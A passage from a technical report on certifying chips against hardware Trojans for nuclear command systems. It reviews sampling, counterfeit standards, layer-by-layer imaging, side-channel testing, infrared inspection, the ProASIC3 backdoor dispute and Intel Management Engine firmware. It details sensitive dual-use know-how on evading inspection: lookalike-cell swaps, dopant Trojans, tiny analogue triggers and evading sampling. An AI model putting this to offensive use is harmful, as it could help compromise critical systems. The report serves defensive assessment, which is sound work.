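The procedure is for finding bad workmanship, such as cracks, weak joints and leaking seals. Analysts X-ray the part, shake it to detect loose particles, measure the gas sealed inside, pull on the tiny connecting wires and look at the metal under an electron microscope. A poorly run production line will often cause the same defect in many parts, so a small sample can reveal it, but a small sample can also mislead. In the primer's gas readings for three parts from one lot, one part had let in air and moisture and the other two were dry. No step in the primer compares the chip's circuit with its design, so an analyst could follow the procedure perfectly and still pass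 a chip with a hardware Trojan.

Separate standards cover suspected counterfeits. SAE International's *AS6171 Test Methods Standard; General Requirements, Suspect/Counterfeit, Electrical, Electronic, and Electromechanical Parts* (2016) sets out tests for parts that a buyer cannot trace to the manufacturer, such as chips from a broker. SAE's *AS6081A Counterfeit Electrical, Electronic, and Electromechanical (EEE) Parts* (2023) covers the independent distributors who sell them. According to *AS6081 Fraudulent/Counterfeit Electronic Parts*, a trade catalogue entry, the revised distributor standard no longer has its own test methods and relies on those in AS6171.

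CALCE (2017), an electronics research centre at the University of Maryland, lists the problems these standards address: used chips sold as new, chips with false markings, factory rejects, unauthorised extra production, clones, forged paperwork and tampered parts. Most of these are done for money, and a counterfeiter makes more by selling more. The number of bad chips therefore tends to be large, so a random sample is likely to include at least one. Someone who mixed 100 recycled chips into the lot of 1,000 would have less than a one in 200 chance of getting past a random sample of 50.

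PJLA's *AS6171 Working Document* (2023), a checklist for assessors who accredit test laboratories, summarises the sampling rules. One plan covers lots of more than 200 parts and another covers smaller lots, and both allow no failures. If a single part is suspect, testing stops and the customer decides whether to resume it, possibly on the entire lot. A laboratory with no authentic part or datasheet limits to compare against may check whether the parts in the lot are consistent with each other. This can expose a lot that mixes old chips with new, but not one in which every chip has the same altered circuit.

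AS6171 is more useful to a certifier for its reporting rule, which requires the laboratory to list the defects that the chosen tests cannot detect or detect with less confidence than the target. The standard matches the tests to five levels of risk, from very low to critical (CALCE, 2022). A nuclear command programme could ask for the same kind of list for Trojans, although the laboratory could include only the types of Trojan it knew about.

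### Drawing the sample and guarding the rest

The formulas hold only if every chip has the same chance of selection. *7 CFR Part 43*, the US Department of Agriculture's sampling regulation, warns that "ordinary haphazard choice" generally does not guarantee this and recommends tools such as tables of random numbers. If an inspector takes chips only from the top of each tray, a saboteur can hide altered chips at the bottom.

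It also matters who chooses the samples. Under a US defence procurement clause in *Subpart 46.2*, the contractor normally selects them at random from the production lot, after giving the government at least 14 days' notice so that it can watch. This is sensible for quality problems, but a saboteur may work for the contractor. A buyer worried about sabotage would do better to wait until the whole lot has arrived, number every chip, draw the numbers in private and pull the chips itself. It should also refuse replacements for the chips it destroys, since nobody sampled the batch they came from.

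The sample describes the lot only on the day it is drawn. Someone could swap the remaining chips afterwards, so the buyer has to control them until technicians install them, for example by sealing them in numbered tamper-evident bags, logging each handover and having two people present whenever anyone opens a bag. IAEA inspectors likewise seal containers they have verified. A seal is useful only if somebody later checks it against the record, and an insider who can obtain fresh seals and edit the record can get round it. The risk of a swap therefore depends on how far the buyer can trust its own staff, which the sampling formulas do not help to estimate.

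### What a clean sample supports

Suppose the inspector opens 258 chips from the lot of 1,000 and finds no alterations. The certifier can write that if ten or more chips in the lot had been altered in a way the examination recognises, a random sample of this size would have missed them all at most 5 per cent of the time. Laboratories working to AS6171 use similarly guarded wording, reporting no evidence of counterfeiting "based on the testing performed".

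This statement applies to the lot as delivered, and the limit is slightly worse for the chips left after testing. Darby makes the same point about weapons. If testers destroy 37 out of 100 and find no defects, up to five of the remaining 63 may be defective. The reliability they can claim drops from 95 per cent for the original 100 to a little over 92 per cent for those 63. In the chip lot, as many as nine of the remaining 742 chips could be altered, so the ceiling on the altered share rises from 0.9 to 1.2 per cent.

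The certifier cannot write that the lot is 95 per cent likely to be clean, because that probability also depends on how likely sabotage was in the first place. If the certifier initially put the chance that somebody had planted ten altered chips at 1 per cent, the clean sample would reduce it to about 0.05 per cent. Starting from the same 1 per cent, the chance of one altered chip would fall only to 0.74 per cent, and the chance that the masks contained a change the examination cannot show would stay at 1 per cent.

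## Comparing a chip's layers with its design

The sampling figures depend on an inspector noticing the alteration when they open an altered chip. The strongest check is to photograph the chip's circuit and compare it, piece by piece, with the file the factory built it from, which can expose a single changed logic gate.

### From a packaged chip to a list of differences

Transistors, the switches that do the computing, sit at the bottom of a chip, with layers of metal wiring stacked above them. Vertical metal plugs called vias connect one layer to the next. Design software arranges standard cells, the chip's stock logic blocks, in rows and fills the gaps with filler cells, which compute nothing. The factory receives a design file that records the type and position of every cell and the shape of every wire.

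An electron microscope can show details a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) across, but only at the surface. To see every layer, technicians must photograph one, grind or etch it away, and photograph the next. In *Trojan Scanner*, a University of Florida lecture, Asadi estimates that reconstructing a complete circuit this way takes months and uses 50 to 100 chips. Scanning only the transistor layer takes hours and uses one chip.

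Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) report the fullest public trial of this shorter method in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. They milled into each chip from the back and dissolved the remaining silicon with a chemical, which exposed the underside of the cells. They then took several thousand overlapping microscope pictures and used software to stitch them into one large image.

Next, the team had to flip, rotate and reshape the image to line it up with the design file, because it was taken from behind, which mirrored it, and small stitching errors had stretched it into a slight trapezoid. A program could then cut out the picture of each cell and find in the file which cell it should be.

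Where the file listed a filler cell, the program searched for vias, which appear as bright dots and indicate a working cell. Where the file listed a logic cell, the program compared the cell's picture with a reference picture of the same cell type from elsewhere on the same chip, and flagged the cell for a person to examine if the two differed too much. This method needs a design file the inspector can trust, but not a golden chip.

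### Thirty-seven changes out of forty

Thorben Moos had designed four chips during doctoral research and had a factory make them in four generations of manufacturing technology, known as 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. Smaller numbers mean more tightly packed circuits. Because nobody could add a Trojan to a finished chip, Moos played the attacker in the trial by making ten changes at random positions in each chip's design file. Four of the changes made the chip differ from its file as if someone had added a logic cell, and six as if someone had replaced one cell with another. The defenders did not know what Moos had changed or where.

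| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined (mm²) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Microscope time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
| Computing time | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |

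The defenders found every added cell. The secret-code backdoor from the start of this report needs about a hundred extra gates, which would have given them many chances to spot it. Replaced cells were harder to find, and the defenders missed half of them on the 28 nm chip. They found all 30 changes on the three older chips, but by the 3/n rule that result is still compatible with a miss probability as high as 10 per cent.

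There were 517 false alarms, about one for every 6,600 cells, and dust or debris caused 161 of them. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports that a single speck or hair could hide a whole row of cells on the 28 nm chip. The team suggested working in a clean room with a microscope built for photographing chips, which should reduce both false alarms and misses.

Editing the design files afterwards was a fair way to test the comparison, because a mismatch looks the same whether the chip or the file has changed. The trial also used real chips, with real dirt and blurred pictures. It may have been too hard in one respect, since a real saboteur would have to wire in any added cells, which would leave further traces. But Moos placed the changes at random, while a saboteur would choose replacements that look like the originals. Edits to a design file also cannot imitate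 changes that leave every drawn shape in place.

### Different cells that look the same

*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, published in March 2026, used the same pictures to study how well a careful saboteur could do. The researchers averaged 50 examples of each cell type to get a clean map of its vias. They then scored each pair of cells with the same width but different functions by the share of vias that did not line up. A pair with 12 of 16 vias matching scores 0.25, and a pair with identical patterns scores zero.

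Five pairs in the 28 nm library scored zero, as did one pair each at 90 and 40 nm. The 65 nm library had no perfect match, but its closest pairs scored 0.03. Most of the lookalikes were logical opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a signal unchanged, and an inverter, which turns a one into a zero. Better pictures would not help an inspector who relies on vias, because the lookalikes have vias in the same places. Photographing the lowest metal layer from the front would do little to tell these opposites apart, since their contacts match too.

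To see what a saboteur could do with such pairs, the researchers altered the layout of Ibex, an open-source processor core. Swapping three cells in a 65 nm version, or two in a 28 nm version, disabled the check that stops ordinary programs from using functions reserved for the operating system. The researchers simulated the altered circuits but did not manufacture them. An inspector who checked only the vias would miss this backdoor, but it has no trigger, so any program that attempted a forbidden operation would expose it. The researchers say a hidden trigger would take many more cells.

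The same study also improved the ordinary comparison by matching via positions. This method found all 24 of Moos's replaced cells, including the three that the first team had missed. It cut false alarms for replaced cells from 343 to 91 at 28 nm and from 136 to 30 at 90 nm. At 65 nm, however, it misidentified bright blemishes as vias and produced more than 5,000 false alarms, compared with six from the older method. At one minute each, a person would need over 80 hours to review them.

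Designers can remove the lookalikes with little effect on a chip's size or speed. Barring nine cell types from the 28 nm design increased its area by 0.013 per cent and slowed it by less than 0.05 per cent. A factory could still insert the barred cells, but the design would no longer contain anything that closely resembled them. The cells have to be barred before manufacture, so this only helps a state that commissions its own chips.

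### What the pictures leave out

Factories add traces of other elements, called dopants, to silicon so that it conducts as transistors require. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Georg Becker and colleagues showed that changing the dopants in parts of a few transistors could permanently fix their outputs without moving any wire or via. They applied this to a design for a random-number generator modelled on Intel's. Its output should have contained 128 unpredictable bits, but the altered version could contain as few as 32 and still pass its built-in self-test. That leaves about 4.3 billion possibilities, which a computer trying a billion a second would exhaust in under five seconds. If a command system took its encryption keys from such a chip, an adversary could read its messages.

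Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues replied a year later in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*. They built a test chip and stripped it down to the contacts just above the transistors. Under an electron beam, regions with different dopants drained charge differently and so differed in brightness. An inspector can therefore see dopant Trojans this way. According to *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, however, inspecting a whole chip would be extremely expensive because it would need more careful preparation, more microscope time and more sacrificed chips.

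Imaging the chip from the back also misses most of the wiring. Asadi lists Trojans that narrow a power line so that the chip wears out early, and acknowledges that the quick scan doesn't find Trojans aimed at reliability. If a saboteur only rerouted wires between existing cells, every cell would also still match the design file. To catch either change, the inspector has to go back to removing and photographing the metal layers one at a time.

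### Scaling up to a modern processor

The chips in Puschner's trial were tiny, whereas a phone processor covers roughly 100 square millimetres and a server processor can be several times larger. At the speed and error rate of the 28 nm test, scanning 100 square millimetres would take one microscope about five months and produce about 37,000 false alarms. Scanning the 258 chips in the previous section's sampling example would take more than a century.

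Current processors also have finer features than the 28 nm chip, so they need finer pictures, which take longer. By Asadi's timings, imaging a chip 1.5 millimetres wide takes about 11 hours with pictures 100 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) wide. With pictures 20 micrometres wide, it takes 11 days at the same number of pixels per picture and the same scanning speed.

X-rays could avoid the layer-by-layer work because they pass through the chip. No X-ray lens can focus sharply enough to show single transistors, so physicists use ptychography instead. They move the sample through a narrow beam in steps small enough that the lit spots overlap, and record the pattern of scattered X-rays at each step. A computer then works out which structure would produce all those patterns. Repeating the process from many angles gives a three-dimensional image.

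A Swiss team reached an X-ray imaging resolution of 15 nanometres in 2017 and later improved it to 4, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. The conference paper *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025) still gave the group's resolution as 4 nanometres. The smallest features in advanced chips measure about 10 nanometres or less, so a resolution of 4 nanometres is sharp enough to show individual transistors.

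However, the sample in the 4-nanometre image was less than 5 micrometres across, and the team had to cut it out of a commercial chip with an ion beam. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that collecting the data took 40 hours, although an upgrade to the X-ray source might cut that to one. A 100-square-millimetre processor would have to be cut into at least five million such samples. Scanning them one after another would take about 23,000 years at the original speed, or nearly 600 years with the upgrade.

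The Swiss group also developed a version called laminography, which tilts a flat chip in the beam so that no sample has to be cut out. It imaged a 16 nm chip at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres, covering a circle 40 micrometres wide in two days. At that speed, imaging a whole phone processor would take more than 400 years. Because of the tilt, the beam never passes through the chip from some directions. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) reports that this left the boundaries between layers ambiguous even after a thorough reconstruction. A group at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, has since imaged an area 0.6 millimetres square, less than half a per cent of a phone processor, at a resolution better than 20 nanometres.

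Resolution this fine normally requires a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays. Few countries have one. The laboratory instrument in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) can resolve features 160 nanometres wide, which is enough to follow the thicker wires but not to identify cells in a modern processor. Reconstructing the images adds to the delay. *BeST* (2026), a reconstruction method, produced images of chip wiring at about 23 nanometres, but one large volume took 35 hours on a graphics processor.

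For now, an inspector who suspects one small region of a chip could use X-rays to examine it closely, but could not certify a whole processor this way. Even a perfect X-ray image might not reveal a dopant Trojan, because dopants make up such a small share of the silicon.

### Leaving no room for a Trojan

Inspecting a finished chip is slow, so designers might instead pack the layout so tightly that a factory has no room to add a Trojan. Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, through a contest using 7 nm chip layouts. Four teams, with 23 chip designers in total, spent an estimated 3,240 hours protecting a set of layouts. Three attackers spent about 1,080 hours trying to insert extra circuits into those layouts.

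The organisers gave the attackers what a dishonest factory engineer would have, including the full layout and the cell library. They also told both sides which parts of the circuit stored sensitive data. The defenders had to meet every timing and manufacturing rule, and neither side could use filler cells or spare logic cells. An attacker can delete fillers without affecting how the chip works and easily hide a Trojan in their place, so the ban forced the attackers to find room among the working parts.

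The attackers still succeeded, as even the most highly optimised layouts had some weaknesses they could exploit. They inserted Trojans with the same kind of automated tool that engineers use for late design corrections, so a rogue engineer would not need to redraw the chip by hand. The contest used only design files, so it did not show whether a saboteur could get such a change past a working factory's checks. Knechtel and colleagues concede that this is hard to prove, although earlier researchers have manufactured chips with Trojans in them. A certifier therefore can't skip inspecting the chip under a microscope just because its layout is full.

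### When there is no trustworthy design file

All the comparisons above require a clean design file. Moos had one because the chips were Moos's own work. A commercial vendor's layout is among its most valuable secrets, so vendors rarely share it, particularly with a customer buying a few hundred parts.

Even with the file, a comparison would miss any Trojan already in the design. Puschner and colleagues assume that the original layout contains no backdoor. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* makes the same assumption and explicitly excludes Trojans introduced through dishonest employees at the design company, sabotaged design software, or malicious circuit blocks bought from other firms.

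The source of the file also matters. If somebody alters a clean design on its way to the factory, the factory's copy is useless as a reference. The buyer needs the version that the design company approved, with a digital signature or other proof that nobody has changed it since.

A buyer without the design file could compare the chip with another one, but as Knechtel and colleagues point out, nobody can count on having a clean chip when the factory is under suspicion. The vendor could also compare the chip with the file in its own laboratory while the buyer's engineers watched. That would be a useful check on the factory, but the buyer would still be relying on the vendor's honesty.

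A state can avoid some of these problems by commissioning its own chip. It would then own the design file, and it could ban lookalike cells and keep the circuit small enough to photograph completely. It would still have to trust its designers, their software and any circuit blocks they bought.

The remaining option is to reconstruct the circuit from the chip itself and work out what every part does. This could succeed for the message-checking chip, because an analyst who recovered the whole circuit would find a comparison with a fixed 64-bit number that the specification doesn't call for. But a commercial processor has billions of transistors and many functions that its maker has never documented, so an analyst who found an unexplained circuit there often couldn't tell whether it was a backdoor.

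## Testing chips without destroying them

Some checks leave the chip working, so a certifier can run them on every part that will go into a command terminal.

### Searching for the trigger

The most direct test is to feed the chip inputs and compare its outputs with the specification. If one secret 64-bit code triggers the backdoor, trying every code at a billion a second would take about 585 years. If the trigger is two particular codes in a row, trying all 2^128 pairs would take about 10^22 years. A trigger can also depend on running time, so a chip whose backdoor activates only after three years of use will pass any test that lasts three weeks. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) notes that factory tests may never activate triggers like these.

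Engineers can do better than random inputs when the trigger depends on signals inside the chip. Suppose a Trojan activates only when eight internal signals all take rare values, each of which occurs in one random test out of 1,000. If the signals are independent, the combination occurs once in 10^24 tests, or about every 32 million years at a billion tests a second. A program that analyzes the design might find inputs that give each signal its rare value in one test out of ten. The combination would then occur about once in 100 million tests, which take a tenth of a second.

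This doesn't help with the secret code. Each bit of an incoming code is already a one about half the time, so the clean design has no rare signal for the program to target. The rare event is a match with the secret number, and only the circuit the saboteur added contains a signal for it.

Buyers of commercial processors usually cannot study the design. *COVERT* (2026) presents a method that identifies rare internal events in one open-source processor, then uses a language model to write programs that should cause similar events in other processors. On two other open-source processors, which stood in for bought ones, the programs covered more than 80 per cent of triggers for the rarest 5 per cent of events. But a saboteur could run the same method and build a trigger from the events it missed.

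Even if a test activates the trigger, it must also detect the payload's effect. Many chips test themselves and compress the results into one short number, called a signature. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) points out that a saboteur can design an alteration that still produces the expected signature. A Trojan that only leaks a key, for example through small changes in power consumption, produces no wrong outputs.

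### Comparing power, timing and radio emissions

A dormant Trojan still has to detect its trigger, so some of its gates may switch on and off before it activates. This switching uses power and emits faint electromagnetic radiation. Connecting the Trojan to an existing wire also slightly slows the signal on that wire. Engineers call these physical traces side channels, and measuring them may reveal a Trojan without activating it.

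Agrawal and colleagues set out the basic method in *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting* (2007). The inspector measures a few chips from a lot, then takes them apart to confirm that they contain no Trojans. These measurements, with an allowance for noise, become the fingerprint for that kind of chip, and the other chips pass if their measurements match it. In power simulations, the method detected Trojans 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the circuit around them.

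At that sensitivity, an inspector could find a hundred extra gates in a circuit of 100,000 gates, and perhaps in one of a million. On the 28 nm chip that Puschner's team photographed, a hundred gates would be about one part in 15,000. Agrawal and colleagues expected that finding even smaller Trojans in chips with tens of millions of transistors would require engineers to design the chips differently.

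The main obstacle is that no two chips are quite alike. Suppose the power consumption of clean chips varies with a standard deviation of 2 per cent, and a Trojan adds 0.01 per cent. A power limit that rejects 2 per cent of clean chips would then catch about 2.02 per cent of altered ones, hardly better than rejecting chips at random. Repeating the measurement averages out instrument noise but not each chip's own deviation. Comparing two parts of the same chip removes some of that deviation.

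*Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (2026) uses a neural network to analyse power readings from clean chips, chips with a dormant Trojan and chips with an active one. An active Trojan markedly changes a chip's power consumption, but a dormant one has a subtle effect that manufacturing variation can mask.

*Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (Tahghigh and Salmani, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need a reference chip, which buyers often can't get. It analyses a chip's electromagnetic emissions statistically to see whether the readings fall into separate groups. In tests on encryption circuits containing four different Trojans, readings taken with a Trojan active were clearly separate from clean ones. However, the Trojan has to be active during the measurement, so the method doesn't help a tester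 who can't find the secret code that triggers it.

Nguyen, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Creating a Backscattering Side Channel to Enable Detection of Dormant Hardware Trojans*, looked for dormant Trojans, meaning those not yet triggered, by sending a signal at the chip and analysing the reflection, which changes with the electrical properties of the circuits inside. Krachenfels, Seifert and Tajik (2021), in *Trojan Awakener*, object that such reflections reveal only larger alterations, and that reliable detection of dormant Trojans comes with many false alarms. They also point out that methods that sort chips into groups need at least one clean chip in the sample. If a factory's altered masks have put the Trojan into every chip in the lot, there is no clean group for comparison.

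### A Trojan the size of one gate

In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) built a Trojan to show how little a test might have to measure. They added as little as one gate to an open-source processor and had the chip manufactured. The trigger is analogue, so it responds to gradually changing voltages as well as to ones and zeros. The Trojan activates only when a particular kind of activity repeats very quickly, and then gives an ordinary program the privileges of the operating system.

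The attack worked on all ten chips that Yang and colleagues tested, at six temperatures from −25 to 100 °C. Five ordinary programs, run at the same temperatures, never triggered it. Five programs are a small sample, but other software is unlikely to trigger the attack by accident, because Yang and colleagues had to write special low-level code to produce enough activity.

In simulation, the trigger drew at most half a microwatt. The processor drew between 6 and 24 milliwatts, depending on its workload, and measurements varied by about ±3 microwatts. In a typical program, the trigger would draw roughly 1/40,000 of the power, well below what Agrawal and colleagues could detect. Yang and colleagues did not run every published detection method on their chips, so this comparison is their main evidence that power measurements would miss the Trojan.

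They also doubted that a microscope would help, because the extra gate looks like all the others. That seems too pessimistic if the inspector has a clean design file. Puschner's team found every added cell, though only by destructive inspection. Yang and colleagues recommended monitoring the processor's behaviour while it runs, and *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2018) proposed circuits to do this. These circuits have to be part of the chip's design, so a buyer can't add them to a finished processor.

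### Test Trojans that are too easy to find

Few researchers manufacture their own sabotaged chips. Many use Trust-Hub, a public collection of circuit designs containing Trojans. *Trojan Playground* (2023) cites a study by Krieg, who checked 83 of these designs against five criteria, including whether the Trojan does harm and whether it stays hidden. Only three designs met all five.

*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Hardware Trojans Design* (2016) had already concluded that the collection covers only a small subset of simple Trojans. According to *ATTRITION* (2022), the collection's triggers use rare signals chosen at random, whereas a saboteur would choose signals that evade the detection methods in use. The collection had not changed since 2017, so it did not keep up with newer detectors. Good results on such Trojans can give a "false sense of security".

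*Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* (2026) tested two common machine-learning detectors on 16 Trust-Hub designs. Both scored worse on a family of circuits when their training examples included none from that family. These detectors analyse circuit designs, but one trained on power readings could have the same weakness. A certifier who sees a high detection rate should therefore ask who designed the test Trojans and whether that person was trying to beat the detector.

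### Looking through the back of the chip

Silicon is opaque to visible light, but infrared light with a wavelength above about 1,000 nanometres passes through it. Andrew "bunnie" Huang, a hardware designer in Singapore, uses this to photograph a chip after it has been soldered to a circuit board. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023), he did this with only infrared lamps, suitable lenses and an ordinary digital camera with its infrared filter removed. The light enters through the back of the chip and reflects off the lowest metal layer. The back must be exposed, as it is in many phone chips and other modern packages.

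Huang's sharpest pictures showed about 1.1 micrometres per pixel, while a logic gate on a 28 nm chip is about 0.8 micrometres tall. An owner therefore cannot identify single gates, but can count the memory blocks, connection pads and other large units, which is enough to expose most counterfeits and substitutions. Huang acknowledges that the pictures cannot show dopant changes.

bunnie studios' *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, a post on Huang's blog, describes a later machine that photographs a whole chip in minutes, at seconds per square millimetre. The electron microscope in Puschner's trial took 36 hours for about one square millimetre. On a 130 nm chip, Huang thinks it should be possible to count the gates. On a 22 nm chip, the picture can limit any extra circuitry to a couple of dozen flip-flops, which are circuits that each store one bit. A flip-flop takes up the space of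 several simple gates, so the secret-code backdoor, with its hundred or so gates, might still fit within that margin.

Huang wants to combine the pictures with the scan test that factories use to find defects. The tester loads patterns of ones and zeros into the chip's flip-flops, lets the logic run for a moment and reads out the result. A Trojan could pass the test by including an unaltered copy of the circuit it changed and using that copy only during the test, but the copy would take up space, and the pictures put an upper limit on how much space is available. But the buyer would need the test patterns, which manufacturers usually keep secret, and manufacturers often disable the scan circuit before selling the chip.

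Hidden memory is easier to rule out. Huang's *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (bunnie studios, 2026) describes how a designer could hide a few kilobytes of memory that appears only after a secret sequence of commands. Adding it to the Baochip-1x, a 22 nm chip packaged for infrared inspection, would not change the chip's size, and the extra power use would fall within normal manufacturing variation. But even a home-made infrared microscope would show the extra block. A single extra row inside an existing block is harder to see, and Huang cannot rule one out. Such a row could hold a copy of an encryption key, though the saboteur would also need to hide the circuitry that uses it.

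According to CNX Software's *Dabao board features open-source hardware Baochip-1x RISC-V MCU (Crowdfunding)* (2026), boards carrying this chip start at $9.50, and no other popular board the site compared combined an open-source chip design with infrared inspection. Even without a design to check against, infrared pictures could help detect a chip swapped in the storeroom, which sampling cannot do. A certifier could photograph every chip on arrival and again before installation. Comparing the pictures would expose a substitute with a visibly different layout, but probably not one altered by a single gate.

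Krachenfels and colleagues got much finer detail with a type of laser microscope that costs roughly a million dollars. They worked on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture. They stopped the chip's clock and made its supply voltage rise and fall slightly, which changed how the transistors reflected the laser and showed which ones were on. By comparing the image with one taken before the chip left a trusted laboratory, they could detect a change to a single gate on 28 and 20 nm chips without activating it. They also detected two Trojans from Trust-Hub.

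This comparison reveals changes made after the first picture, but not a backdoor that was already there. Krachenfels and colleagues had to remove capacitors from every board and replace the voltage regulators on two of the three. Because a board needs those capacitors to work reliably, they suggest fitting switches that disconnect them during inspection. They expect the method to work on chips with fixed circuits, but they did not test any, and it might miss changes made only to the metal wiring.

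### A backdoor or a test function?

The best-known hidden function found in a commercial chip sold to military customers was in the ProASIC3, an FPGA made by Actel, later part of Microsemi. *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* (Skorobogatov and Woods, 2012) showed that, contrary to the chip's documentation, a customer's circuit design could be read back out of it.

The researchers started with the chip's test port, used the maker's own software to learn the known commands, then tried the undocumented ones in different combinations. Measuring the power drawn during each command helped them tell the functions apart. One function was unlocked by a secret key, which they extracted with a more sensitive side-channel measurement. With the key, an attacker could copy the customer's design, replace encryption keys or permanently damage the chip. The search worked because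 the test port accepted a manageable set of commands and the chip responded measurably to them. A tester can't count on those conditions when a trigger is hidden elsewhere.

eeNews Europe's *microsemi tackles fpga security worries* reported that Microsemi denied there was a risk. The company summarized the researchers' claim as that a hacker with the key could get into an internal facility typically reserved for factory testing and failure analysis. It said that it disabled this facility in the chips it shipped, and that there was "no designed feature that would enable the circumvention of the user security".

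An early draft had leaked in May 2012, and headlines such as Schneier on Security's *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (2012) drew attention to where the chips were made. Robert Graham, in Errata Security's *Chinese/military backdoor* (2012), saw no evidence that anyone had planted a backdoor and thought the researchers had encouraged the talk of China. He also criticised Microsemi for avoiding the fact that the researchers had read out data the company had said was unreadable. Skorobogatov, in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, denied ever claiming that China was responsible and wrote that Microsemi had since confirmed the function was its factory test interface.

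Skorobogatov and Woods accept that chip makers often leave undocumented test commands in their products. They call the one they found a backdoor because it gave access to customer data that should have been inaccessible. Both descriptions fit, since a function built for testing also gave anyone with the key control that customers didn't know about. For a certifier, the maker's motive matters less than whether an adversary could get the key, and the researchers' table lists the extraction time as hours.

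Because the function is part of the silicon, no software update can remove it. Skorobogatov and Woods developed ways to make the attack slower and more expensive, but only a redesigned chip would end the risk. The ProASIC3 had been on sale since 2005, so customers had been installing it for about seven years before the two researchers published their findings.

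## Examining the hidden controllers and microcode in commercial processors

A commercial server contains several smaller computers besides its main processor. They run their own firmware, and some start before the main processor and keep working after it shuts down. Antivirus tools and system logs run under the operating system, so they can't monitor these computers. Inspecting the chips under a microscope can't rule out a backdoor either, because the firmware may contain one even if every cell matches the design file.

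### What comes with the processor

Intel builds a controller called the Management Engine into the chip that links the processor to disks, networks and other devices. The engine powers up the machine and starts the main processor. Almost all traffic between the processor and outside devices passes through that chip, so the engine can reach nearly all the data on the computer, according to Positive Technologies' *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode*. Intel's server processors run a different firmware package with much the same functions, according to the developer mjg59 (2017) in the same source.

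AMD's counterpart, the secure processor, sits inside the main chip. It checks the startup firmware and, in servers, manages the keys that encrypt memory.

A baseboard management controller is a separate computer on the server's motherboard, with its own memory, storage and operating system. Staff use it to run the server from another building. One login gives control of the screen, keyboard and power switch, and lets the user start the server from a remote disk image or replace its firmware (Moore, 2026, *Lights Out*). The controller runs whenever the server has mains power, even if the server is off. On one Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) model, it can also read and write a 16-megabyte window of the server's memory without the server's operating system detecting it.

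Microcode is the instructions inside a processor that define how it carries out machine instructions. The basic version is in permanent memory on the chip. The maker can issue patches, which the startup firmware or the operating system loads each time the machine starts.

| | Who can read the code | Who signs updates | What an owner can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Management Engine | Intel; outsiders have unpacked much of it | Intel | Most of it, through an unsupported setting |
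| AMD secure processor | AMD; outsiders have reverse-engineered parts | AMD | Some functions, but not the controller itself |
| Baseboard management controller | The server maker; outsiders can unpack most makers' firmware | The server maker, though some products barely check | Network access, usually; the whole controller only on some boards |
| Microcode | The processor maker; Intel encrypts its patches | The processor maker | Patches, but not the built-in microcode |

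Signatures protect these parts against outsiders, because a valid signature shows that an update came from someone with the maker's signing key. But a dishonest employee, a government that can compel the maker, or a thief who has copied the key could sign a backdoor, and the server would install it.

### The setting that stops most of the Management Engine

In 2017 three researchers at Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, found a way to stop most of Intel's Management Engine. Intel gives motherboard makers software for configuring the engine, and copies circulate online. The researchers noticed a field called "reserve_hap" in the software's files, with a comment that it enabled "High Assurance Platform (HAP)". The Register's *Intel ME controller chip has secret kill switch* (2017) describes High Assurance Platform as a security framework developed by the US National Security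 Agency (NSA). When the researchers turned the setting on, the engine stopped responding to the operating system.

To learn why, the researchers traced the engine's startup code. They first had to work out how Intel had compressed it, since the tables needed to decompress it were not public. The engine's first program sets up clocks and power, waits for confirmation that the main processor has started and its memory is ready, and then launches the engine's other programs. With the setting on, it loops at that last step until the machine restarts or shuts down. The engine did not crash with the setting on, even when the researchers deleted modules it normally needs. They found no code that could take it out of this mode.

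Four modules and a program in permanent memory still run, so the setting gives no protection against a backdoor in any of them. The researchers could not read the permanent memory, so they relied on pre-release firmware that appeared to contain a copy of its program. The setting also changed something in Boot Guard, Intel's check on the startup firmware, but they could not find out what. Pearson (2017), in *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode*, a reply on a firmware developers' mailing list, described the engine as "limited but NOT disabled" and said that AMD's secure processor could not be removed either.

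Intel told the researchers that it had made the change at the request of equipment makers, whose customer was evaluating the High Assurance Platform programme. It said the setting had undergone only "a limited validation cycle" and was not officially supported. A certifier who relies on the setting therefore has an outside team's analysis of one generation of firmware and no promise from Intel that later generations behave the same way.

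Deleting the firmware outright doesn't work, because the processor can't start without the engine. If an owner removes too much of it, the machine may shut down after about 30 minutes. Removing the engine's settings files, a second way of switching it off, worked on desktop firmware but not on the server version.

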